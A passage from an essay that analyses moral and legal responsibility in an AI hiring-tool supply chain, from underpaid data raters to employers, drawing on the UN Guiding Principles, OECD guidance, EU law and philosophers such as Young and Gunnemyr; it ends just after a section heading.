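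The most radical approach is to give up modules and build each system with the people it is for. Mary Gray and her colleagues did this with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting them weekly for 19 months to create a patient intake form. It is hard to imagine doing the same for a hiring tool with hundreds of customers. Asking suppliers better questions seems the most realistic of the three approaches, since buyers of physical goods already do it.

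### Cause, contribution and direct links

Companies that ask such questions are carrying out due diligence, a continuing duty to find, prevent and remedy harms linked to their business. The main international standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They apply to companies of every size and sort them by their involvement in a particular harm:

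| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own conduct produces the harm | Stop or prevent the harm and provide a remedy |
| Contribution | The company produces the harm together with others, or leads someone else to produce it | End its contribution, help to provide a remedy, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm |
| Direct link | A business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services, but the company neither caused it nor contributed to it | Use its leverage to get others to prevent or reduce the harm |

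A direct link can run through several companies and does not require a direct contract. An employer can therefore have a direct link to raters whom its supplier's contractor hired.

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of another party in the chain. A company that has too little should try to gain more, for instance by offering incentives or working with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. If it cannot replace the supplier, it can stay, but it should keep trying to gain leverage and accept any damage to its reputation.

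According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adapted this approach to AI in guidance published on 19 February 2026. The guidance (OECD, 2026) addresses suppliers of inputs (including data-labelling firms, cloud companies and investors), organisations that develop and operate AI systems, and organisations that use them. Under the guidance, all should adopt a policy, look for harms, prevent or reduce them, check the results, report publicly and help to provide remedies.

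One of the OECD's hypothetical cases closely resembles the situation of the raters in Nairobi. A company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys images from a supplier whose staff label thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many of these workers suffer psychologically, and the supplier gives them no support. The supplier causes the harm, and the developer is directly linked to it. But if the developer keeps buying the images and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it. This fits Martha Nussbaum's argument that people who keep ignoring a responsibility become guilty of neglecting it.

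In another case, a company sells a staff-monitoring system to a warehouse operator with a reported record of illegal union-busting, and the operator uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the system's intended use is likely to cause harm, the system lacks adequate safeguards, and the customer's record increases the danger. If a university obtains the same system for research and then monitors its own employees without their consent, the seller does not contribute, because it has no reason to expect this. Whether a company contributes to a harm or is merely linked to it therefore depends heavily on what the company could foresee, as fault liability does.

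The OECD lists ways to use leverage, such as putting conditions into contracts and rewarding responsible suppliers with long-term orders. A seller of AI can also withhold updates, customer support or the servers on which a system runs, which gives it influence long after the sale. The OECD suggests concentrating due diligence on "control points", the few companies that deal with many others, such as chip makers and developers of large models. If one of these does its own due diligence properly, its customers need not investigate every company further up the supply chain. This would save a lot of work, but a small customer may find it very hard to get such a company to answer its questions.

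OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the guidance does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment, though it considers the document useful. TUAC, a trade-union body that advises the OECD, made a similar complaint in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. The guidance is also voluntary, so companies may choose not to follow it.

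### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU made part of this approach compulsory in its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, but narrowed the directive before it took effect. The amendments came into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that this cut the number of companies covered by 70%, and cites a count of 2,907 remaining. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and companies must comply from July 2029.

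The employee threshold applies only to EU companies, which could produce odd results in AI. An American model developer with 3,000 employees and €2 billion in European sales would have to comply, while a French developer with the same number of employees and the same sales would not.

Companies in scope must examine their "chain of activities". In the 2024 text, this includes upstream partners that help produce a good or service, but downstream it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products. A large model developer would have to look into the raters' working conditions, but not into how employers use its model to reject applicants. Under the amendments, where harms are equally likely or equally severe in several areas, a company may give priority to those that involve its direct partners, according to a European Parliament summary. An employer could then examine the fine-tuner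 before the contractor that hires the raters.

The amendments also changed the rules on compensation. The original Article 29 made companies liable throughout the EU for damage caused by intentional or negligent breaches of their duties to prevent and end harms, unless their business partners alone had caused it. EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal to Amend the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2025) explains that the amendments removed this common basis for liability and left the question to national law. A rater's chance of compensation may therefore depend on which country's law applies. National authorities can still fine companies that neglect their duties.

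### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role more explicitly. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hiring chain, the model developer is the provider of a model, the fine-tuner is the provider of a system, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system.

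The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

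System providers have the heaviest duties when a system is high-risk. Software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates generally falls into this category. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, keep records, and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, they must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. They must also give deployers clear instructions and monitor how the system performs after sale.

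Deployers of high-risk systems must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious problems to the provider. An employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The employer could have become a provider, with all the duties above, if it had told an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants. Adjusting a pass mark within the range that the fine-tuner planned for would not make it a provider. The original provider must normally still cooperate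 with the new provider and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

Fine-tuning a model can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model. In July 2025, European Commission guidelines set an indicative threshold for the computing used in fine-tuning, at a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Its duties as a model provider are then limited to the changes it made.

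Suppose the model in the hiring example has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text. If the fine-tuner trains the model three times on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it processes 1.5 × 10⁸ tokens at 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, for a total of about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold is about 110,000 times higher, so the fine-tuner does not become a model provider.

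Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a small amount of training on biased ratings can make a model unfair. The hiring tool's fine-tuner is the provider of a high-risk system regardless of how much computing power it used, so this weakness matters more for products outside the high-risk categories, where a fine-tuner may have few duties of either kind.

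Most of these duties do not apply yet. The duties of model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems including those used in employment screening. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives it as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

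### The hiring chain by role

If the employer recruits in the EU, the UN categories and the AI Act would probably divide the chain like this:

| Party | Unfair rejection of older applicants | Low pay of the raters | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor in Nairobi | Contribution if it supplied unfair ratings that it should have noticed | Cause | No main role, though it may need a written agreement with the fine-tuner |
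| Compute provider | Direct link at most | Direct link at most | None |
| Model developer | Direct link, or contribution if it carelessly made the gap worse | Direct link if it buys ratings there, and contribution if it ignores the problem | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Fine-tuner | Contribution, because it knew of the gap and gave no warning | Direct link, or contribution if its prices make decent pay impossible | Provider of a high-risk system |
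| Employer | Cause, because it set the pass mark and rejected the applicants | Direct link through the fine-tuner | Deployer |

The UN categories allow remedies other than money, and could help the rejected applicants in ways a lawsuit might not. For example, the employer could have a person reread the CVs of all the older applicants who narrowly missed the pass mark, without requiring any of them to prove anything first.

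The AI Act protects the raters much less. Its duties mainly concern how AI systems affect users, the people subjected to them and the public, so a provider could comply fully while its contractor paid the raters very little. The due diligence directive covers a model developer's upstream labour but not the downstream use of its model. It does not apply to the fine-tuner, whose $2 million in revenue is far too low. Only the voluntary standards call for the fine-tuner to consider both groups.

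### Harm that falls between roles

Even a careful list of duties can be incomplete. Suppose the high-risk rules already applied to the hiring tool. The fine-tuner would have to describe the tool's performance for particular groups where appropriate, and it might report the results by age at a pass mark of 50. The employer would have to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If the instructions didn't cover higher pass marks or counts by age, the employer could follow them without discovering the age gap. The fine-tuner's duty to monitor the tool after sale comes closest to covering this, but the employer holds the results. A strict regulator might find that one of the two companies had done too little. It would be much safer to require the count by age explicitly and name the company that must do it.

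Some harms would occur even if everyone did their job. Homogenisation could be one, if many employers' tools shared a model and each had an age gap small enough to pass its tests. Each provider is responsible for its own system and each deployer for its own use of it, but nobody is responsible for looking at the labour market as a whole. Low pay can arise in the same way. The fine-tuner's purchasing manager gets a good price, the contractor delivers on time, and both do their jobs well by their employers' standards.

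Defenders of the role view can reply that people can change roles. Zheng points out that there were once no electricians or web designers, and says that someone performing an existing role well should consider, among other things, creating new ones. Article 25 changes roles in a limited way when it turns a deployer into a provider. A legislature could go further by giving a regulator the task of comparing hiring tools across employers and noticing when they all reject the same people.

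This is a good reply, but it leaves open who has to redraw the roles. That duty cannot come from a role that does not yet exist, so Zheng would look for it in existing roles, such as legislator, manager or citizen. Practically everyone has at least one of these, so the result is close to Young's view that all participants share responsibility for reform, and Zheng accepts that the two models cover the same people. Roles then mainly help to decide what each person should do.

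Legislators can also make roles smaller. When the EU narrowed its due diligence directive in 2026, thousands of companies lost a future legal duty to look into the conditions of people like the raters. The vote did not immediately change the companies' suppliers, their contracts or the raters' pay. If the companies already had a moral duty to the raters, it is hard to see how the vote could have ended it.

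## Does taking part in the chain create a duty?

If a vote in Brussels cannot end a company's duty to the raters, the duty must come from something other than the law. Iris Marion Young thought it came from taking part in the process that harms them. Mattias Gunnemyr (2020) replies in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that some outsiders are responsible for an unjust process and some participants are not. On his account, taking part seems to matter because most participants have also contributed to the injustice, gained from it, wronged somebody or acquired the means to help.

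These four possible grounds lead to different conclusions in four invented cases. A chip maker sells processors to the cloud company in the hiring example and doesn't know that anyone uses them to score CVs. A model developer bought ratings from the Nairobi contractor for three years, knowing that the raters earned too little and that it could afford to pay more, but has since closed its AI business and now makes batteries. An heiress with $50 million in farmland owns no technology shares and doesn't use AI, but could easily pay for a legal clinic for the raters. Finally, a 32-year-old man needs a job, and every large employer in his field screens applicants with the hiring tool.

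### What counts as contributing

Young wrote that people are responsible because they "contribute" to unjust processes or have a "connection" to them, but never defined either word. In *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2018), Maeve McKeown identifies three possible meanings of connection in Young's work and objects to each. Existential connection is roughly the idea that people share a world before they do anything in it. McKeown thinks this inspired Young but does not fit a theory in which people become responsible through their actions. Dependent connection means relying on other people's work, as a shopper relies on garment workers. It cannot fully explain responsibility in Young's theory, because she also holds victims responsible, and they are not the ones relying on the injustice. Causal connection fails because no individual can be said to cause a structural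 injustice.

On McKeown's own reading, as Gunnemyr reports it, people are responsible for practices they reproduce, meaning practices they keep going by acting within them. But reproducing a practice looks a lot like helping to cause it. Gunnemyr points out that whether it counts as a cause depends on the theory of causation. For H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a cause has to stand out from the background, and buying one pair of shoes does not. For the philosopher David Lewis, it is enough to influence when or how something happens, even if only through a series of steps, so one purchase could count.

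Barry and Ferracioli argue that Young rejected liability too quickly because she assumed that a liable person's act must have made a difference to the harm. Courts don't always require this, as with the two contractors whose ratings were each bad enough to ruin the tool. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald (2016) give the example of ten people who push a rock down a hill onto a car when any five of them could have done it.

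The employers that buy the hiring tool are in a similar position. Suppose 200 employers subscribe and the fine-tuner needs 120 to stay in business. No single employer keeps it in business, but each belongs to groups of 120 that would be enough to do so. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, 80 other employers would have to leave before the outcome depended on any one of those remaining, so each employer makes a real but very small contribution, with a degree of responsibility of 1/81.

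Young has a good reply to Barry and his co-authors. If liability covers everyone who renews a subscription, it can hardly involve blaming them all. Barry and Macdonald accept this and say that people may have to bear some of the burden of reform without being blameworthy. But liability without blame, shared by thousands of people and requiring them to help with reform, is close to what Young proposed. The main remaining disagreement is about how much the past should count.

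Barry and Macdonald also object that Young faults the liability model for lacking evidence that her own model needs too. Someone still has to work out where an unjust process begins and ends, and who has power over it. This is partly right, but evidence of power is often easier to find than evidence linking one company to one person's harm. The Nairobi contractor could probably say which client's price determines what it pays, even if nobody can trace one client's payment to one rater's hardship. Mistakes about power also tend to do less damage, because a company that overestimates its influence wastes some effort, while a company wrongly found liable has to pay for harm that others did.

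The chip maker shows why contribution needs limits as a basis for duty. The hiring tool needs chips, but it also needs electricity and somebody to clean the data centre. Hilbert describes an AI system's output as a composite of human intentions, added layer by layer. The chip maker's intentions concern speed and heat, so they add almost nothing that puts older applicants at a disadvantage. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) would trace responsibility through everyone whose judgement a model reflects. In the hiring chain, these people include the raters, who contributed more directly to the scores than the chip maker did and are among the worst-off people involved. So a list of contributors is a poor guide to who owes what.

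Barry and Macdonald limit responsibility to harm that an agent could have foreseen, including by making reasonable efforts to find out, and could have avoided without great sacrifice. When clothing companies said their supply chains were too complicated to control, campaigners told them to invest in monitoring. The chip maker can't be expected to trace every processor to the CVs processed on it, but it could ask its few largest customers how they handle complaints about data work. Its duty is weak at first and becomes stronger once somebody brings it evidence of a problem.

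The developer that now makes batteries no longer contributes at all. Gunnemyr notes that Young left open whether shareholders lose their responsibility when they sell their shares. If they do, a developer's easiest response to a complaint about the raters is to leave the supply chain. Barry and Macdonald avoid this result by distinguishing reasons to stop contributing to a harm from reasons to make up for past contributions, which leaving does not satisfy.

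Hannah Arendt thought that Germans who withdrew from public life under the Nazis could avoid guilt by doing so, according to Beck's *Two forms of responsibility* (2020). But she still considered their withdrawal politically irresponsible, because it served the self and not the world. The developer has a much weaker excuse than those Germans did, since it could have stayed and paid the raters more.

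### Gains from other people's losses

The philosopher Daniel Butt holds that people can acquire obligations to the victims of an injustice by benefiting from it, even if they did not choose to benefit. In the hiring chain, part of this benefit can be estimated from the earlier figures. Doubling the raters' pay would require the fine-tuner to raise its prices by 15%. If the doubled pay would be fair, an employer that spends $40,000 a year on its subscription saves $6,000 because the raters are underpaid.

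*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* explains that a duty based on benefit normally requires the victim's loss and the other person's gain to have a common source, typically a wrongful act or policy. This requirement would largely exempt the chip maker, which would sell about as many chips if the raters earned twice as much. It would not exempt the developer, which profited partly from underpaying the raters and kept those profits when it changed industry. The heiress has gained nothing, so she would have no duty on this ground.

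The requirement is somewhat hard to apply to structural injustice, which may involve no wrongful act. Defenders of the benefit ground could answer that the employer's $6,000 comes out of the raters' pay whether or not anyone acted wrongly. That seems reason enough to treat an unjust process as a common source too.

The man of thirty-two is harder to judge. The same age gap that keeps older applicants out may have helped him get his job. Barry and Wiens (2014) complain that those who base duties on benefit have neglected contexts in which it is implausible to say that innocent beneficiaries owe duties to the victims, and his may be one of them. It would be harsh to ask him to give up a job he needs because of a fault in software he never chose. But if the employer offered to reread the older applicants' CVs, he could not fairly object that he might lose his job.

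McKeown's excuse for ordinary people applies to him because he contributes inadvertently and under what she calls "social duress" in her book (quoted in The Irish Times, 2024). The excuse frees him from blame, but a blameless person can still have gained at someone else's expense.

Barry and Macdonald find a different problem in Young's parameter of privilege, which sometimes means benefiting from an injustice and sometimes means being able to change one's behaviour without hardship. The people who benefit most may not be those who can change most easily. Working conditions are often worst in factories that supply the cheapest shops, so poor shoppers may gain most from sweatshops, while rich shoppers could more easily pay extra. Similarly, a small charity might be able to afford the hiring tool only because ratings are cheap, while a bank would barely notice a price rise. Young's defenders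 should probably treat benefiting from an injustice and being able to change without hardship as separate considerations.

### Outsiders who could help

Gunnemyr borrows his main example from McKeown. Parents in northern Thailand and neighbouring countries sell teenage girls to brothels, under contracts that bind the girls until the owner decides they have repaid their price with interest. Gunnemyr thinks that outsiders who have never taken part in this trade still have a responsibility to act if they could weaken it with little sacrifice, for instance by improving local incomes and changing social norms. He adds that people who campaign against fur farming usually don't buy fur, so Young's theory cannot explain why they feel responsible.

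McKeown responds that practically everyone takes part in the global economy and so shares responsibility for every unjust process within it. Gunnemyr doubts that buying bread at a supermarket could make someone responsible for brothels in Thailand. He also imagines scientists who, after years cut off from the world economy, discover something that would greatly help garment workers. They too seem to have a responsibility, though McKeown's broader principle does not apply to them.

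Beck agrees in principle but notes that real isolation is now almost impossible, because plastic waste and greenhouse gases reach everyone. The heiress's bank probably uses AI. But if banking there makes her a participant, the word "participant" no longer distinguishes her from an employer that buys the hiring tool.

A better reply for Young is that the heiress has a duty of charity, not justice. The raters can complain to the employer in particular because its business relies on them, but the heiress does not wrong them if she spends her money on malaria nets instead. Gunnemyr's outsiders seem to owe something more definite because he describes people who are unusually well placed to help with little sacrifice, like someone walking past a drowning child. If only the heiress could get the raters a lawyer, her duty would be much more like the outsiders'.

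Gunnemyr also finds a tension in Young's theory. All four of her parameters concern what people are able to do, so she uses ability to decide what participants should do while denying that it could make anyone responsible. He can see no satisfying explanation for this. But taxes often work this way. Living in a country makes someone liable for its income tax, and their income determines how much they pay. A foreigner with a larger income doesn't owe that country anything. So Young's position is consistent, even if the brothel example counts against it.

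Beck tries to avoid the dispute by defining responsibility by its aim. Interactional responsibility concerns how people treat those they deal with directly, while structural responsibility concerns actions meant to change the structures in which those dealings take place. Contributing to an injustice is a strong reason to have structural responsibility, but Beck thinks that common humanity can sometimes be enough. The heiress can therefore have structural responsibility, although this account doesn't establish how much weaker hers is than the employer's.

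Under Beck's definition, a developer that raised the raters' pay only to prevent a strike would not have taken structural responsibility, because it did not intend to change the structure. This is odd, since the raters would still be paid more. Beck could reply that the developer's intentions help predict what it will do next, because it may well cut their pay again once the threat has passed.

Ability also limits the other grounds. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* cites Onora O'Neill's view that obligations make no sense for agents who cannot carry them out. The applicant can do almost nothing alone about how companies screen CVs. The developer still has money, and it may be the only party with records of which raters worked on its data.

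### Having wronged someone

The developer knew that the raters earned too little and could have paid them more, so it wronged them. Starting to make batteries does not undo that wrong. The fine-tuner that concealed the age gap also wronged the rejected applicants. Hardly anyone denies that wrongdoers owe something to their victims, so wrongdoing is the most secure of the four grounds for a duty.

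Wrongdoing is also the narrowest ground for a duty. The chip maker, the heiress and the applicant have wronged nobody, and if wrongdoing were the only ground, the victims of an injustice without a culprit would have no claim on anyone. Young wanted to fill this gap.

Beck agrees with Martha Nussbaum that neglecting a structural responsibility can deserve blame. But a chip maker can neglect a responsibility only if it already has one, so its neglect cannot explain why it has that responsibility.

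A legal proposal that Barry and Macdonald discuss faces the same difficulty. The legal scholar Gunther Teubner suggests "interface liability", under which each member of a network would have a duty to coordinate with the others and be liable for harm resulting from poor coordination. In the hiring chain, where nobody counted results by age, this might make several companies liable. Such a law could be useful, but a legislature would still need a moral reason to impose the duty on those companies.

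### Too many people, too much to do

Someone who took part in forty unjust processes and spent an hour a week on reforming each would be doing the equivalent of a full-time job. Gunnemyr mentions single parents with several badly paid jobs, who can hardly be expected to reform the garment industry as well. The philosopher Carol Gould adds that Young comes close to blaming victims by giving garment workers responsibility too.

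Young's main answer is that her model lets people choose how to act. Gunnemyr adds that they can perhaps also choose when. He also partly supports her view that victims have something to contribute, crediting a union campaign with improving Cambodian garment workers' conditions "from terrible to just really bad". But some workers would lose their jobs if they spoke out, and some people will die before they have a real chance to act. Even the mild criticism Young allowed seems misplaced to Gunnemyr for these people, like telling a student to read a book she has no way of getting.

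He therefore makes two changes. People without a reasonable opportunity to act have no responsibility until they get one. For everyone else, the responsibility is a strong reason to act, but other duties can outweigh it. A girl locked in a brothel is excused altogether. A garment worker who could join a union but would then be unable to feed her family has a responsibility, but her family's needs outweigh it. This distinction would matter for a rater in Nairobi who reasonably decides not to join a union, because the rater may still owe something less demanding, such as answering a researcher's questions anonymously.

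The 32-year-old man probably has no duty while he is looking for work. Beck cites Arendt's view that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse, because political responsibility requires some power. Once the man has the job and has joined the staff association, he could reasonably be expected to support a request for results broken down by age.

Barry and Macdonald distinguish how much a responsibility requires from how easily other considerations can override it. This answers much of the remaining objection, that Young asks too much. If the raters' union writes to the employer to ask who sets their pay, replying takes an hour, and it is hard to imagine a good excuse for refusing. Campaigning for a new labour law could take years, and people can have many good reasons not to do it. The objection is therefore convincing for campaigns but not for replying to letters. Beck thinks the most important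 demand on large companies is to refrain from sabotaging progressive legislation. Refraining takes no time, though it may cost them money.

McKeown answers John Rawls's version of the complaint. Rawls gave institutions the job of correcting unjust economic patterns because it would be too difficult for individuals. McKeown concedes that individuals cannot redistribute the world's wealth. But they can press governments and companies to do so without working out the effects of every purchase.

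McKeown (2022) is less convincing on how many people are responsible. In *Responsibility*, she calls the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea that everyone is responsible for everyone else "utterly overwhelming". Yet Gunnemyr quotes her earlier claim that political responsibility today is "limitless", which seems no less overwhelming.

### More than one ground

| Case | Contributed | Gained from the injustice | Able to help | Wronged someone | Probable duty |
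|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Yes, remotely | Hardly | Yes, through large customers | No | To ask questions, and to do more if it learns of a problem |
| Developer that left | Yes, in the past | Yes | Yes | Yes | To compensate the raters and support reform |
| Heiress | No | No | Yes | No | To help somebody, though not necessarily the raters |
| Applicant aged thirty-two | Hardly | Perhaps | Hardly | No | None for now |

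No single ground explains all four verdicts. Contribution doesn't distinguish the chip maker from the electricity company, or explain why the raters owe so little. If only gains mattered, the applicant might owe more than the chip maker. If only ability to help mattered, the heiress would owe as much as the developer, and if only wrongdoing mattered, nobody but the developer would owe anything.

An account that combines the four grounds works better if it treats ability differently from the other three. An agent has a reason to help particular victims if it contributed to the harm, gained from it or wronged them. A remote contribution or an unavoidable gain gives only a weak reason. An agent must be able to help to have any duty to act, but ability alone normally supports only a general duty to help people in need.

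Gunnemyr's own conclusion is similar, but he treats ability as a ground like the others and adds communal ties as a fifth. He suggests that shoppers and garment workers belong to one community, in a loose sense, because they take part in the same industry. This comes close to making participation itself a ground again, and the four verdicts hold without it. Participation is still useful as evidence, because contracts and invoices show who takes part in an AI supply chain, and those parties are the obvious ones to ask about contributions and gains.

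Critics might object that the combination is an arbitrary list. One reason to group these grounds may be that each gives the raters a complaint against a particular party. They can tell the developer that it knowingly underpaid them and kept the profits, and they can tell the employer that its subscription is cheap because they are underpaid. They can tell the heiress only that she could help, which is equally true of every other rich person.

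## How should duties be divided by power, benefit and capacity?

Even if the companies in the hiring chain admit that they owe the raters and the rejected applicants something, they still have to agree on how much each of them owes. Young's four parameters (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) offer some guidance on what each should do, though she did not want to calculate shares. Philosophers writing about climate change have worked out rules for dividing the costs of a shared problem.

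### The parameters, link by link

A company's position depends on which injustice is at issue. The employer can change the pass mark in a minute, but it can affect the raters' pay only through the fine-tuner. Taking both injustices together, the hiring chain looks roughly like this:

| Party | Power | Privilege | Interest in reform | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Very little individually | None | Strong | Considerable if they can form a union |
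| Contractor | Sets pay and shifts, within what clients pay | Some | Mixed, since it would welcome higher fees but not inspections | Some, with other contractors |
| Compute provider | Could cut customers off, but cannot alter the tool | Large | Weak | Large, through industry bodies |
| Model developer | Large, over the model and as a buyer of ratings | Large | Weak | Large, through industry bodies |
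| Fine-tuner | The most direct control of the tool | Modest | Mixed | Little |
| Employer | Chooses the tool and the pass mark | Cheap screening | Mixed, since it loses good older candidates | Some, with other employers |
| Older applicants | Very little | None | Strong | Little, unless a union or campaign takes up their case |

The raters have the strongest interest in better pay and almost no power to obtain it. If interest determined who should do the most, some of the poorest people in the chain would have to do most of the work of reforming it. Young's 2003 lecture suggests a better way to read this parameter. She thought people in less advantaged positions should often take the lead in proposing remedies, and that their voices should have particular influence. On this reading, the raters' interest gives them a say in what the reform should be, while power and privilege help determine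 who supplies the money and effort. For example, the raters might choose longer contracts over higher rates, and the developer would help pay for the contracts.

The political theorist Mara Marin accepts that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but objects to basing the differences on who benefits or has more influence. She argues that people have the power to transform unjust structures because those structures make them the agents they are. Her argument usefully corrects the table's treatment of the raters, who have little influence over anyone's decisions but are the only people in the chain who can refuse to rate CVs.

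The fine-tuner has the most control over the tool but far less money than the developer or the cloud company. Its power suggests that it should do a lot, but its modest privilege suggests otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* removes much of this conflict by distinguishing who should act from who should bear the cost. For instance, poor countries might have to switch to clean energy while richer ones pay for the equipment. In the hiring chain, the fine-tuner could retest the tool with results that the employer supplies, and the developer and the cloud company could pay most of the bill. A duty to act can also depend on others agreeing to pay. The contractor may have no duty to double the raters' pay until its clients agree to cover the increase.

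Young's lecture also mentions the degree of injustice, though she did not count it among the four factors. People have a greater responsibility to act where an injustice violates basic rights, affects many people and lasts a long time. If the companies can afford only one reform this year, this factor would favour raters who have lived below subsistence level for years over applicants whom one faulty tool rejected last spring. The applicants might come first if most large employers used the same tool.

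### Three rules for splitting a bill

Climate ethics has three well-known rules for sharing costs. Under the polluter pays principle, each party pays in proportion to its emissions, or more generally to its contribution to the problem. Under the beneficiary pays principle, each party pays in proportion to what it gained from the activities that caused the problem. Under the ability to pay principle, parties with more resources pay a larger share.

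As an invented example, suppose the five organisations in the chain want to fund an independent monitor that would count the tool's results by age, inspect the raters' pay and publish both. It costs $100,000 a year. All the shares below are invented too, and a share of 10 means $10,000:

| Party | By contribution | By benefit | By ability | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
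| Compute provider | 10 | 38 | 34 | 27.3 |
| Model developer | 35 | 40 | 50 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuner | 20 | 8 | 5 | 11.0 |
| Employer | 30 | 12 | 10 | 17.3 |

The compute provider's bill ranges from $10,000 to $38,000 depending on the rule, because it supplied only general-purpose machines but earns a lot from the chain and has plenty of money. The developer pays the most and the contractor the least under every rule, so they would do so under any choice of weights. The weights do affect whether the compute provider pays more than the employer. If the benefit and ability rules get equal weight, it pays more until contribution accounts for about 56% of the total weight.

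The contribution rule has the most obvious appeal but is the hardest to apply. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, points out that it requires an identifiable harm, an identifiable victim and a way to trace the harm to a particular agent's conduct. Greenhouse gases mix so thoroughly that nobody can trace a storm to one country's emissions. The hiring chain leaves better records, but the developer's figure of 35 would still be a judgement. If three companies each skipped a check that would have prevented the harm, Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each the full degree of responsibility, 1, which does not settle how to split the bill.

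Contributors may also no longer exist. Page discusses this problem for states, and in the hiring chain the fine-tuner might go bankrupt and leave its $20,000 unpaid. Others may have been excusably ignorant. The cloud company could say it didn't know its machines were scoring CVs. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that ignorant contributors have less reason to object to paying if they also gained from the harmful activity, because paying may leave them no worse off than if they had never taken part. But this reply relies on the benefit rule to defend the contribution rule.

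The benefit shares depend heavily on what counts as a benefit. The table counts everything each party earns or saves through the tool, but the raters object only to what others gain because the raters are underpaid. The cloud company would rent out about as much computing power if the raters earned twice as much, so its share would be close to zero if only those gains counted. Most of its $38,000 would then move to the companies that get cheap ratings. For the cloud company, the choice between these two measures matters more than the choice between the three rules.

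Ability to pay avoids these problems because it ignores the past, but that is also the main objection to it. Page compares Australia and Germany. In 2006 Australia had a slightly higher income per person, at about $35,500 against Germany's $32,300, so by this rule it should pay a little more per person. But since 1900 Germany had emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide per current inhabitant, compared with about 580 for Australia. Similarly, two equally rich developers would owe the same amount even if one had always paid its raters well and tested for age bias.

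The rule also needs a definition of ability. Page distinguishes absolute wealth from what he calls effective wealth, which also depends on how cheaply a party can act. If the developer and the fine-tuner split a bill in proportion to their revenues, given earlier as $5 billion and $2 million, the developer would pay $2,500 for every dollar the fine-tuner paid. In the table, it pays only ten times as much. That ratio makes sense only if ability includes access to the tool and knowledge of how it works, both of which are much harder to measure than revenue.

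The philosopher Simon Caney argues that the polluter pays principle has so many gaps that ability to pay must play a crucial role. He adjusts for history, so that countries that grew rich cleanly owe less than those that grew rich by polluting. Page replies that Caney gives no deeper reason for treating one principle as basic and using another to correct it. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's combination does not distinguish between emissions that are easy and hard to avoid, and that under it poor people would owe very little even for costs they created. Page's own account gives wealth, past contribution and benefit separate roles in the successive stages of identifying, allocating and discharging the burdens.

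Combining the rules seems unavoidable, but a simple average is hard to defend. The heiress with farmland could easily have afforded to help the raters, but that alone gave her no special duty to them. If ability to pay is a condition of having a duty rather than a reason for one, it should limit what a company pays, not set its share. Averaging only the contribution and benefit columns gives the contractor $3,500, the compute provider $24,000, the developer $37,500, the fine-tuner $14,000 and the employer $21,000. Each company would then show whether it could afford its share. The fine-tuner probably could, since $14,000 is 14% of its profit. The contractor might take its $3,500 out of the raters' wages, which would defeat the purpose, so the others should probably excuse it. Caney's argument still applies to any share a bankrupt contributor leaves unpaid, because somebody has to pay it and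 the richer companies can do so with the least hardship.

### Young's refusal to calculate

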